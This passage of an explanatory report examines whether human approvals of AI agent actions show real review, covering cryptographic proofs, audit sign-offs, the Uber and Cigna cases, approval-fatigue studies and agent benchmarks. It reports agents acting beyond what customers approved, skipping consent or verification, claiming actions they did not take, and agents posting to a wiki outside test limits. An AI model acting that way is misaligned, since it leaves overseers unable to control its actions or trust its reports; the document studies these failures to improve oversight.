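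Small devices can produce such evidence too. Kiri and colleagues built a proof of execution for a cheap microcontroller that runs a neural network. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, and a small protected part of the chip monitors the function as it runs and stops it if anything interferes. The resulting proof covers the challenge, the code, the input and the output. Producing it added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. If the function reads a sensor directly, the proof also covers the reading. Their security claims exclude physical attacks on the chip, which matter more for a device on someone's desk than for a server in a guarded building.

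### Proofs that need no trusted machine

Cryptography can also prove that a computation followed a rule, without relying on a chip. The prover produces a string, and the verifier runs a check that a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The proof is *succinct* if it stays small and quick to check even when the computation was long, and *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. With a zero-knowledge proof, a bank's software supplier could show that a permitted engineer signed the patch without revealing the patch or which engineer signed it.

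*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) applies this to an agent's requests. The public part of the claim identifies the agent and the policy version, and contains a single-use number, a time, and hashes of the request and its context. The private part contains the agent's secret key, the request itself and any confidential facts that the policy depends on. The proof shows that the prover knows private values that match the public ones and satisfy the policy. If someone presents it for another agent, request or policy version, the check fails. The paper sketches the arguments for these properties and leaves full proofs to later work.

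The prototype covers part of this design, linking a proof to one agent and one plan but not to the context. It expresses its rule as 531 constraints, which are equations that the private values must satisfy. Its proof system, Groth16, needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs. Groth16 also wouldn't withstand an attacker with a large quantum computer. The check on the single-use number depends on a trusted gateway, because a proof alone can't show that nobody has used the number before.

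Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also point out that a proof about a request doesn't show that the agent then carried out that request. The agent could prove that 7c1e complies with the policy and then install something else. They suggest confirming the action with trusted hardware or signed receipts from the system that carries it out. The proof removes the need to trust whoever judged the request, but the verifier still has to trust the hardware or the system that signs the receipts at deployment.

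### Proofs that carry a history

*Proof-carrying data* extends the idea to a chain of steps. Each message travels with a proof that its whole history obeyed a rule. Suppose a series of machines passes on messages z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. The machine that produces zₙ also produces a proof πₙ of this claim:

> There exist a previous message zₙ₋₁, a proof πₙ₋₁ and a local input wₙ such that the rule allows the step from zₙ₋₁ to zₙ with input wₙ, and πₙ₋₁ is a valid proof for zₙ₋₁.

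The proof for z₃ thus shows that the step from z₂ to z₃ was allowed and that z₂ had a valid proof. The proof for z₂ shows that the step from z₁ to z₂ was allowed and that z₁ had a valid proof, and so on back to the start. The verifier checks only the last proof, which needn't grow with the number of steps.

For the timeout patch, z₁ could be the source code 7c1e as the agent submitted it. The rule for the next step requires the engineer's valid signature on 7c1e as the local input, so z₂ is the same code marked as approved. The rule for the third step requires the build server to have compiled z₂ correctly, which gives the program d40a as z₃. The proof covers the compilation itself, so whoever receives d40a with its proof knows that the program comes from source code that the engineer's key signed. With in-toto, the recipient would need the layout and all the signed records, and would have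 to trust the build server's key.

The proof covers only the messages that led to d40a. If an agent installs another program directly, that program has no proof, so there is no false one to detect. To prevent this, the servers have to refuse any program that arrives without a valid proof.

Proving a large compilation this way would take far more computing than the compilation itself. Jin and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs about AI models as impractical because they need so much more computing than hardware attestation. A more realistic version might prove only the signature check and leave the compilation to an enclave or a reproducible build.

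### Certificates of validity

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching a proof to an agent's action before the agent carries it out. Somebody writes the policy as a logical formula, and a compiler turns it into polynomials whose value is zero when the formula is true and positive when it is false. An equation a = b becomes (a − b)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if either factor is.

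Suppose the policy for a deployment is that the submitted code equals the approved code, and that the signer is either the engineer or a deputy. If p and a are numbers that stand for the submitted and the approved code, s is the signer, and the engineer and deputy have the numbers 5 and 8, the formula becomes

(p − a)² + (s − 5)² × (s − 8)²

If the engineer signed and both codes have the number 712, the value is 0 + 0 × 9 = 0, so the action complies. If the agent changes the code and p becomes 715, the value is 9 and the action fails. A real policy would also need constraints to check the signature, which take many more terms.

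One of Gabbay's examples illustrates how a certificate can show the steps that led to a result as well as the result itself. To certify that 2² = 4, the prover supplies a table of the steps 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, in which each later step points to the one before it. A table that contains only 2² = 4 is true but fails the check, because its pointer leads to a step that isn't there. A deployment policy could likewise reject good code if the step in which the engineer approved it is missing.

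The finished certificate names the policy, the action, the public facts about it, and the approved key and settings for checking proofs, and it includes the proof. The receiving system checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails. It doesn't have to trust the agent, look inside it or repeat its work. Gabbay would use existing systems for the proof, and cites 2021 work by Boneh and colleagues on proof-carrying data among those systems' foundations. The proposal doesn't report the overhead, which Gabbay leaves to future work.

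A certificate doesn't show that the policy was sensible, that the compiler had no bugs or that somebody chose the proof system's settings properly. Someone who writes "s = 5 or s = 8" and forgets that the deputy left the company last year will get valid proofs of compliance with a bad rule. The verifier therefore has to read the policy, and a regulator would probably need help reading it in polynomial form.

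### Where the engineer comes in

In all of these designs, a program can prove what it did with the engineer's signature, but the signature comes from outside the program. The enclave receives it as a message. In proof-carrying data it is the local input w₂, and the proof shows only that a valid signature exists. A script with access to the engineer's key could also supply a valid signature.

The definitions differ on whether the approver must be human. SLSA requires a trusted person to be human, but the platform identifies that person only by an account. Yu and colleagues say that the party who authorises an operation is typically a person but may also be another agent. Anyone verifying signatures in their protocol would therefore have to find out separately whose keys were used.

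*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a key's holder signed, which can be done reliably, from proving that a person understood and intended the particular effect, which is still an open problem that more cryptography can't solve. Binding the approval to the exact patch narrows the gap, because the engineer at least had the chance to see that patch.

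Hardware can link a signature more closely to the person giving it. The engineer's key could be kept in a small device with its own screen and fingerprint reader that signs only after a matching touch. With a proof of execution like Kiri and colleagues', the device might also show that the patch was on the screen for 40 seconds before the engineer touched the sensor. This wouldn't show that the engineer read the patch, because the proof would be the same if they had spent those 40 seconds on the phone.

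## The view that an approval on file does not show that anyone reviewed

Sceptics about approval records argue that a record can be authentic even if nobody reviewed the change. They can grant that the company has a gate no agent can bypass, a log nobody can alter and a key only the engineer can use. If the engineer approves the timeout patch without opening it, the patch still passes the gate, the log still records the approval accurately and the signature is still valid. This evidence shows that someone clicked a button or used a key, but the company wanted a person to examine the patch.

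An approval may even be slight evidence against a review. Suppose that engineers who read patches reject 5% of them, and that engineers who don't read them approve everything. Once a patch has reached an engineer, the probability of an approval is 95% if the engineer reads it and 100% if not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95. A rejection would be far better evidence of reading, but the company has that evidence only for patches it didn't deploy.

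### The intent gap

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between proving that a key's holder signed and proving that a person understood the effect. The gap is widest in long chains of agents. A person approves a goal such as "stop the payment failures", one agent divides up the work, and another changes the code, with no cryptographic record of the models' reasoning in between.

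The review describes two ways to narrow the gap. A system can ask the person about the consequential action itself, or someone can formally prove that the action falls within the original instruction. A bound approval uses the first method, but it can't ensure that the engineer reads the patch.

A mistake can also occur before anyone signs. In an example from *From Intent to Execution Grant*, a payment is correctly bound to a named recipient, but an earlier step chose that recipient by misinterpreting the request. The system would detect a later change of recipient, but not the original error. Likewise, if the engineer wanted a longer timeout for one slow bank and the patch lengthens it for every bank, the hash and signature will still match.

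*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that developers use the word "verified" for two different things: that an action follows the rules, and that it does what the user wanted. A system can only estimate the second, even afterwards, because nobody can observe what was in the user's mind. The paper also cites an argument from Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property. That is weaker support, since the theorem doesn't stop anyone from checking a particular program. (The "semantic intent gap" in *AI Identity* (2026) is a different problem, in which an attacker hijacks an agent's reasoning while its code stays intact.)

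The argument about minds is sound, but it applies more to understanding than to review. A review consists of actions such as opening the patch, reading the changed lines and looking up how long the banks take to answer, and a colleague at the next desk could watch much of it. Evidence of a review can therefore be much better than evidence of understanding, and auditors, courts and insurance regulators have had to decide how much evidence of review to demand.

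### Sign-offs in financial audits

In many companies, a manager compares the month's figures with the expected figures and signs to confirm the check. Auditors call this a management review control, and in the United States they often have to judge whether it works. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, addressed this in Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 in October 2013.

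According to *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013), a Center for Audit Quality summary for audit firms, confirming that somebody signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. Asking management isn't enough either. Auditors typically look for evidence of how the reviewer found and investigated significant differences, and of what the reviewer concluded. They also consider what size of difference would prompt an investigation, what information the reviewer used, and whether the reviewer had the competence and authority to act.

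An auditor who treated the timeout patch this way would ask what would have made the engineer object, and what the engineer did about the last patch that looked wrong. The auditor also couldn't rely on working payments as proof that the engineer had reviewed the patch. CAQ notes that the auditing standard requires auditors to test the control directly, and that finding no errors in the accounts doesn't show that the control is effective.

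This guidance requires more than proof of a review, because a conscientious reviewer who doesn't understand the figures would also fail the test. Testing a sample of a manager's reviews is also better evidence that the manager generally reviews properly than that a review took place before a particular signature.

A second reviewer checks auditors' work before they issue an opinion, and that review can fail too. In December 2013 the PCAOB reported that firms' methods for this review were generally consistent with the standard but didn't always produce a proper review. In a number of deficient audits, the second reviewer should have caught the problem.

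### Uber's risk team

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Four Uber drivers relied on this right after Uber permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud. It said that specialist staff then investigated under internal protocols, and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

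On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its staff influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków risk team spoke to a driver after a first warning before deciding what to do. The court held that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' side.

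Uber said it had interviewed the remaining driver in person before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court found that this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

Both courts considered the same procedure, but the first accepted a description of how it was meant to work, while the appeal court wanted to know what the staff had done in these cases. The interview was good evidence because the driver had been there and could have denied it. The appeal court didn't have to find that the Kraków staff never opened the other three files. The claim that they conducted a real review might have been undecidable under Zhao's scheme of three verdicts, but a court has to rule for one side, and Uber lost because it was the party that should have had the evidence.

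CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that its Dutch counterpart later fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending drivers over suspected fraud, and for suspending or removing them over low ratings, without any human involvement. Uber disputes part of this and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

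### Cigna's signed denials

In many American states, an insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed some of these refusals without opening the patients' files, according to company documents and former employees. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and the mismatches went to the doctors in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

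The signatures were real, and the doctors had the authority to give them. The evidence against a review came from the timing. The average was 1.2 seconds per claim, so at least 96% of the claims must have taken less than 30 seconds, because 4% at 30 seconds each would account for the whole average (0.04 × 30 = 1.2). A doctor can hardly open a medical file and weigh it against the coverage policy in that time, so these figures come close to proving that most of the claims had no individual review.

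The numbers are more credible because they came from internal documents. Cigna tracked how many cases each doctor cleared and sent out monthly scorecards. Its managers presumably wanted to measure output rather than convince a regulator that reviews took place, so they had little reason to make the review times look longer.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to pay routine claims faster. The Maryland Insurance Administration said that if the doctors were rubber-stamping the software's output, they would find it difficult to comply with state law. Two Cigna members later sued in California, where insurers must give each claim a "thorough, fair, and objective" investigation, The Hospitalist reported.

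Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the system, told ProPublica that requiring a manual review of every refusal would be an "administrative hassle". On that view, people had already done the thinking when they drew up the list. Many companies similarly let an engineer approve a whole class of agent commands in advance. That can be sensible for harmless commands, but a signature on each case then suggests that someone examined the case, when they only examined the rule once.

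### People approving what AI agents do

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than most managers or doctors are asked for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry.

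Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic published the figure in August 2026, when it replaced most of these prompts with an automatic check. A perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they look harder at those, although they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another one.

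An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

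Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since even near the start the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands. Some may have trusted the agent too readily (automation bias). Others may have read the command and not seen the danger, or not cared much about a test environment that held none of their own work. The published results can't separate these explanations. Anthropic was also using the study to justify a change to its product. Even so, with a catch rate of only 13.6%, an approval in this setting is very weak evidence that the command was safe. Even if the testers approved every safe command, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by only 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.16.

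People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on an automatic reviewer. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

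The third group did worst. By a calculation from Yan's totals, about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead in that group, compared with roughly 40% when people decided on every action and 46% with the automatic reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that the agent carried out in this group. Some may have read the request and welcomed an action they hadn't asked for. The approvals don't show which participants did this and which clicked without reading.

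Approval prompts often give users little to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some products ask only "Allow this action?" and that most show a raw command on a single line. Designers reserve the most informative displays, such as a comparison of old and new text, for file edits and whole plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, for instance because it showed the command "python3 setup.py" but not the code inside that script. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes a similar problem for cryptocurrency users, whose wallets often ask them to sign long strings of characters that only a program can interpret.

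Asking for more approvals can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards. One asks a person about five actions, and the other asks about hundreds, so its reviewer is tired when a malicious action arrives. To illustrate with Anthropic's figures, suppose the second guard sends its reviewer every dangerous command, and the tired reviewer stops 5% of them. The first guard might send only half of them, but a fresh reviewer who catches 17% of those would stop 8.5% of the total, giving more protection with far fewer approvals on file.

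### Whether fuller traces would help

One reply is that the company should record more than the click. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission website, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show six months later what a doctor saw before overruling an AI system, and whether the doctor could still intervene at that point. In a reply, Priem points out that such facts exist only at the moment of decision, so a system has to capture them then.

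Records of what the engineer's screen showed are useful mainly for ruling out a review. If the screen showed only "Allow this action?", the engineer didn't review the patch there. If it showed the full patch, a review was possible, but the company needs other evidence to suggest that one took place.

| Trace | What it makes unlikely | How it can appear without a review |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the patch open | A reflexive click | The engineer takes a phone call |
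| Files opened and scrolled | Approval of unopened files | The engineer flicks to the end |
| Questions asked | No contact with the author of the patch | The engineer always asks "Has this been tested?" |
| Written reasons | An approval with no stated basis | The engineer pastes in a sentence or asks a language model for one |
| A correction to the patch | A completely unread approval | The engineer asks for a trivial change of name |

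Suppose that 95% of engineers who read a patch keep it open for at least a minute, and that 20% of those who don't read it also leave it open that long because they get distracted. (These numbers are invented.) If engineers read half of the patches they approve, a time of at least a minute raises the probability that the engineer read the patch from 50% to about 83%, and a shorter time lowers it to about 6%. Now suppose the company announces that every review must last at least a minute. Some engineers will start leaving patches open without reading them. If the share of non-readers who do this rises from 20% to 80%, a time of at least a minute raises the probability only to about 54%. Cigna's timings were informative partly because nobody had set a minimum time for the doctors.

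Written reasons used to take some effort to fake. An engineer who wrote "30 seconds is safe because the slowest bank gives up after 25" had probably checked something first. Now a language model can write that sentence from the patch, and so can the agent that wrote the patch. In the same discussion, Shiraki worries that people will rewrite their reasons later to suit the outcome, and proposes recording the reviewer's aim and the limits of their authority at the time of the decision. A protected log can prevent later rewriting, but it also preserves reasons that were written without thought.

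Better traces depend on the content of the patch or involve someone else. If the engineer points out that one bank times out after 20 seconds, and the agent then lowers the timeout to 15, the two versions of the code are evidence that somebody looked closely, provided the objection didn't come from a model. A conversation with the engineer who runs the payment service would leave a witness, as Uber's interview did. But a good patch may need no correction and prompt no conversation, so most careful approvals won't leave these traces. A company could require them every time, though engineers would soon learn which small correction satisfies the rule. It could also test reviewers by slipping in proposals it knows are bad.

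### Whether an accountable approver is enough

Another reply to sceptics is that an approval only needs to establish who is responsible. A person who signs a contract without reading it is usually still bound by it. An engineer who signs for the timeout patch has similarly accepted responsibility, whether or not they read it, and the prospect of answering for an outage gives them a reason to read it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* sets roughly this goal, that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. However, in a 2026 industry survey that the review cites, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

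Whether an accountable approver is enough depends on the rule. The company in the running example lets the agent deploy only after a named engineer has *approved* the exact change, and a bound signature can show that, as long as the engineer controls the key. But in the GDPR case, Uber needed a person to have taken a real part in the decision, so it didn't help that somebody there was no doubt answerable for closing the accounts. BDK Advokati concludes that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. California's duty to investigate claims also concerns what the insurer does, so a doctor's willingness to take the blame wouldn't fulfil it.

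None of these rules requires proof of what a reviewer was thinking. The Amsterdam court was satisfied with an undisputed interview, and auditors accept evidence of how a reviewer dealt with discrepancies. The sceptics are right that a signature doesn't meet these standards, but a company can meet them without closing the intent gap.

Accountability also works badly when approvers can't realistically examine what they sign. One Cigna doctor refused about 121,000 claims in two months. Spending even five minutes on each would have taken more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. An engineer who has to approve hundreds of commands a day is in a similar position and can be blamed after an outage for missing something that nobody in that job could have caught.

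## How often a correct outcome hides a skipped step

The reviewed and unreviewed timeout patches are an invented example, but tests of customer-service agents provide thousands of real runs. Researchers have the end state of each run and a transcript of how the agent reached it, so they can count *corrupt successes*, runs that reach the correct end state while breaking a required procedure. The published counts are high, but they cover many kinds of broken rules, only some of which resemble a missing approval.

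### What a matching database can establish

In τ-bench, one of the benchmarks Kamath and colleagues used to test their rules, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades each run by comparing the final database with the one a correct run should produce.

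The policy also requires the agent to get the customer's explicit consent before it changes anything. The customer gives that consent in the conversation, and the database doesn't record it, so an agent that rebooks the right flight without asking gets the same score as one that asked first. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful run, and they give a missing confirmation as their example.

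*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's cheap ticket and offered a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 could book. The run got full marks because the expected database contained no changes. If GPT-5 had made the booking, it would have scored zero.

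In another run of the same task, Mistral-Large-3 offered to cancel the ticket, which the policy forbade, and the customer told it to go ahead. The conversation ended before the agent did anything, so this run got full marks too. The database can therefore be unchanged after a correct refusal, an unfinished booking or an improper promise. Similarly, if the payment service still has its old 5-second timeout, the engineer may have rejected the patch, or the agent may have crashed before asking.

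### How many successes were corrupt

Cao and colleagues tested three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four trials per task. GPT-5 also acted as the judge. It received the policy, the expected result and the full transcript of each run, and looked for six kinds of failure:

- breaking the policy
- misstating the policy
- misstating data, such as a price
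- claiming an action that didn't match what the agent did
- ignoring the customer's wishes
- leaving a question unanswered

A success counts as corrupt if the judge finds even one of these, however slight.

| Model | Tasks | Correct result | Correct result and no violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
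| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The share of corrupt successes ranges from 27% to 78%. Judged by results alone, Mistral did better than Kimi on retail tasks, but Kimi completed more of them without a violation. The gap between correct results and correct results without a violation widens if the agent has to get a task right every time. GPT-5 reached the correct result in all four trials on 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

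These figures depend on the judge. To check it, Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it had marked as corrupt and confirmed 124 of them (95%). Most of the mistakes came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable", or from the way the simulation ended. The researchers didn't do the same for the successes the judge had passed, so the check shows that false alarms were rare, but not how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs and might have been lenient with them.

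*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports an even higher figure. The paper's program, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check each transcript against them. The researchers ran it on 424 transcripts from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds telephone customers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 of those (83%).

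Reviewers who read transcripts still need to check results. When Sharma and colleagues used one of AgentPex's scores to predict which runs had failed, the score flagged only 48% of the failures at the threshold they report. An agent can write the wrong value to the database even when the conversation looks proper.

### How many of the violations were skipped steps

The range of 27% to 78% includes false statements as well as skipped steps, so it is not a rate of missed approvals. According to the tables in *Beyond Task Completion*, the 131 corrupt airline successes contained 178 errors. In 95 of these (53%), the agent said something false or unsupported about the policy or the data. In 22, its words didn't match its actions, often because the customer agreed to something that the agent then didn't do. In 11, it ignored a wish or left a question unanswered. In the other 50 (28%), the agent's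 actions or decisions broke policy.

Policy breaches are the closest match to a skipped review. Each of the three models made 200 airline runs (50 tasks, four times each), and about 296 of the 600 runs succeeded. About 50 of those successes, or 17%, included a policy breach, ranging from 11% for GPT-5 to 29% for Mistral. This is only a rough guide to missing approvals. The count includes cases where agents offered compensation they shouldn't have or transferred a customer to a human for no good reason, and it leaves out at least one unconfirmed action that Cao and colleagues counted elsewhere.

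In a few runs, the agent clearly acted without the approval it needed. One customer chose a travel certificate for a refund. The system rejected the certificate, so Kimi sent the refund to the customer's gift card without asking again. The expected database also showed the refund on the gift card, so the run got full marks. The same thing happened with a second customer.

In another run, Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69. The customer agreed, but the agent then made a change that cost $209. The database again matched the expected one. This is like the engineer approving a timeout of 30 seconds and the agent deploying 90, which happens to be the best setting. The payments would work, but the approval on file would be for a different change. A bound approval would have stopped both agents, because the refund method in one run and the price in the other did not match what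 the customer had agreed to.

False statements can also undermine a review that does take place. In one GPT-5 run, a customer falsely claimed to have Gold status. The agent looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but then transferred the customer to a human with a summary that said "Gold member". The database was correct, but the person who took over would have started with false information. An engineer who reads only the agent's summary of a patch could be misled in the same way.

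AgentPex's 83% is even further from measuring how often approvals were missed. Claude's most common breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. It did this in 128 of 140 runs, so this rule alone could account for nearly all of the 83%. In a detailed example, AgentPex also faulted Claude for not looking up two reservations again after cancelling them. That step came from a plan AgentPex had written for itself, and the airline's policy may not have required it.

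Another model, o4-mini, skipped a more important step. It changed an account seven times without first checking who the customer was, in at most 5% of its 140 runs. All the models in these two studies now have stronger successors, so the percentages may have changed, but the weakness in the scoring doesn't depend on the model.

### Whether the records contain approvals at all

To measure missed approvals directly, researchers need records of when approvals were given. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such records in three collections of agent runs that other researchers had published to study security and safety. They wanted to check the runs against a simple rule that a risky action needs an earlier approval.

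| Collection | Records | With an explicit approval | With timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 0 | none |
| STAC | 483 | 6 | none |
| R-Judge | 571 | 2 | none |

When the record doesn't include approvals, the rule flags almost every risky action, whether or not anyone would have approved it. In AgentDojo, it flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs, so a flag multiplied the odds of an attack by only about 2.4. A simple list of risky actions would have produced the same flags.

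The approvals are missing from the AgentDojo runs because the user had no chance to give them, not because they went unrecorded. Each run has exactly one user message, which states the task at the start, so the user can't respond to anything the agent proposes. STAC has longer conversations, and a search of the users' messages found wording that granted permission in 39 of the 483 runs. That wording came before the harmful step in only three of them.

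Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, where the policy requires consent. In 1,039 of them (52.5%), the customer clearly gave permission before the agent changed the database. About 89% of the runs included a change, so permission came first in roughly 59% of the runs that needed it. Some of the remaining 41% may have followed the policy, because a customer can agree in words that the search doesn't recognise. The search also didn't check whether the agent then did what the customer had agreed to, so it would probably have counted the case where the customer approved $69 and paid $209 as having permission.

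In one STAC run, the agent made four calls: a search, a read, "confirm_for_deletion" and "delete". The rule raised no alarm because a call named as a confirmation came before the deletion. Like "action_confirmed" in Kamath and colleagues' tests, that call may never have reached a person.

Kekatos and colleagues recommend recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the identity of an approval, and the state of the system before and after. They had to write their own logs to test rules with a time limit, such as one that permits an export 12 hours after consent but not 48 hours after. They caution that a field for approvals will stay empty if the user never has a chance to approve anything. A company with the timeout patch could have the same problem if its agent's log has a column for the approver but the agent deploys at night, when no engineer is there to answer.

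### What happened when agents could skip the check

Unlike these studies, *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026) compares the same cases with and without a compulsory check, using a simulated electricity network. Language-model agents had to decide whether groups of solar installations could send more power into the network without pushing the voltage over its limit. They could call an automated checker, which read separate meters and in some cases tried out part of the change. If the checker accepted the settings, it issued a token valid only for those exact settings.

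In the voluntary version, the network carried out whatever the agent submitted. In the mandatory version, it carried out an approval only if the agent had a token for exactly those settings. The two sets of instructions differed by one sentence. Xia paired each voluntary run with a mandatory run that used the same case and meter readings, and each agent had 298 runs in each version. For comparison, Xia also ran a simple script that never called the checker.

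| Agent | Checker | Runs that used it | Unsafe requests that ended over the limit | Safe power released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | voluntary | 93% | 10 of 164 | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mandatory | 99.7% | 12 of 164 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | voluntary | 100% | 11 of 164 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | mandatory | 100% | 14 of 164 | 79% |
| Script | voluntary | 0% | 72 of 164 | 97% |
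| Script | mandatory | 0% | 0 of 164 | 0% |

Making the checker mandatory didn't reduce the agents' violations, and the small increases are well within what chance would produce. The agents already used the checker nearly every time, and almost all of the remaining violations happened because the checker had accepted an unsafe setting. The requirement did prevent the script's violations. The script caused 72 when it could skip the checker and none when it couldn't, although the network then refused the script's safe requests too.

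In the voluntary version, 23 approvals were carried out without a matching token, and none of them pushed the voltage over the limit. Someone who looked only at the network afterwards could not have told that these approvals lacked a valid check. Treating a violation as a sign of a skipped check would also have flagged the wrong runs, because the violations came from settings the checker had accepted, apart from one tiny excess caused by the checker's own trial step. With only 23 such approvals, the true rate of violations among them could still be as high as 12% at 95% confidence.

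An agent that usually checks can also skip the check. In an earlier experiment in the same study, agents could read the meters but did not have the finished checker, and they usually read the meters without being told to. When the case data included a note saying that verification was not required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full without reading a meter.

The checker was a program, so only part of this applies to human review. The token works like an engineer's bound signature, and in the mandatory version every change the network carried out had a token. The experiment also suggests that a required review can be no better than the reviewer. Most of the checker's misses involved records that listed equipment on the wrong one of the network's three phases, and the checker relied on the same records as the agent. An engineer who judges the timeout patch from the agent's own notes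 could miss an error for the same reason.

But the checker runs its whole procedure every time an agent calls it, no matter how many calls came before, so its token shows that the check took place, while an engineer's signature can't show that a review did. Agents may also be less willing to consult a person than a program if the answer takes an hour instead of a few seconds. The 93% and 100% are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would ask an engineer if it had the choice.

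### Real incidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed cases in 2026 in which their agents acted outside a test's limits or used the internet in unintended ways. The cases took different lengths of time to come to light, and the reasons for the delay also varied.

On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written to a dormant German wiki for software developers. They found about 17,000 posts on a site with around 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Some of the pages had been deleted, so a visitor who read only the current pages would have missed them. The researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history.

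OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the case similar to misalignment it had already reported, and that the field had no clear standard for such reports. So OpenAI had known about the posts, and the public learned of them only because outsiders could read the wiki's history.

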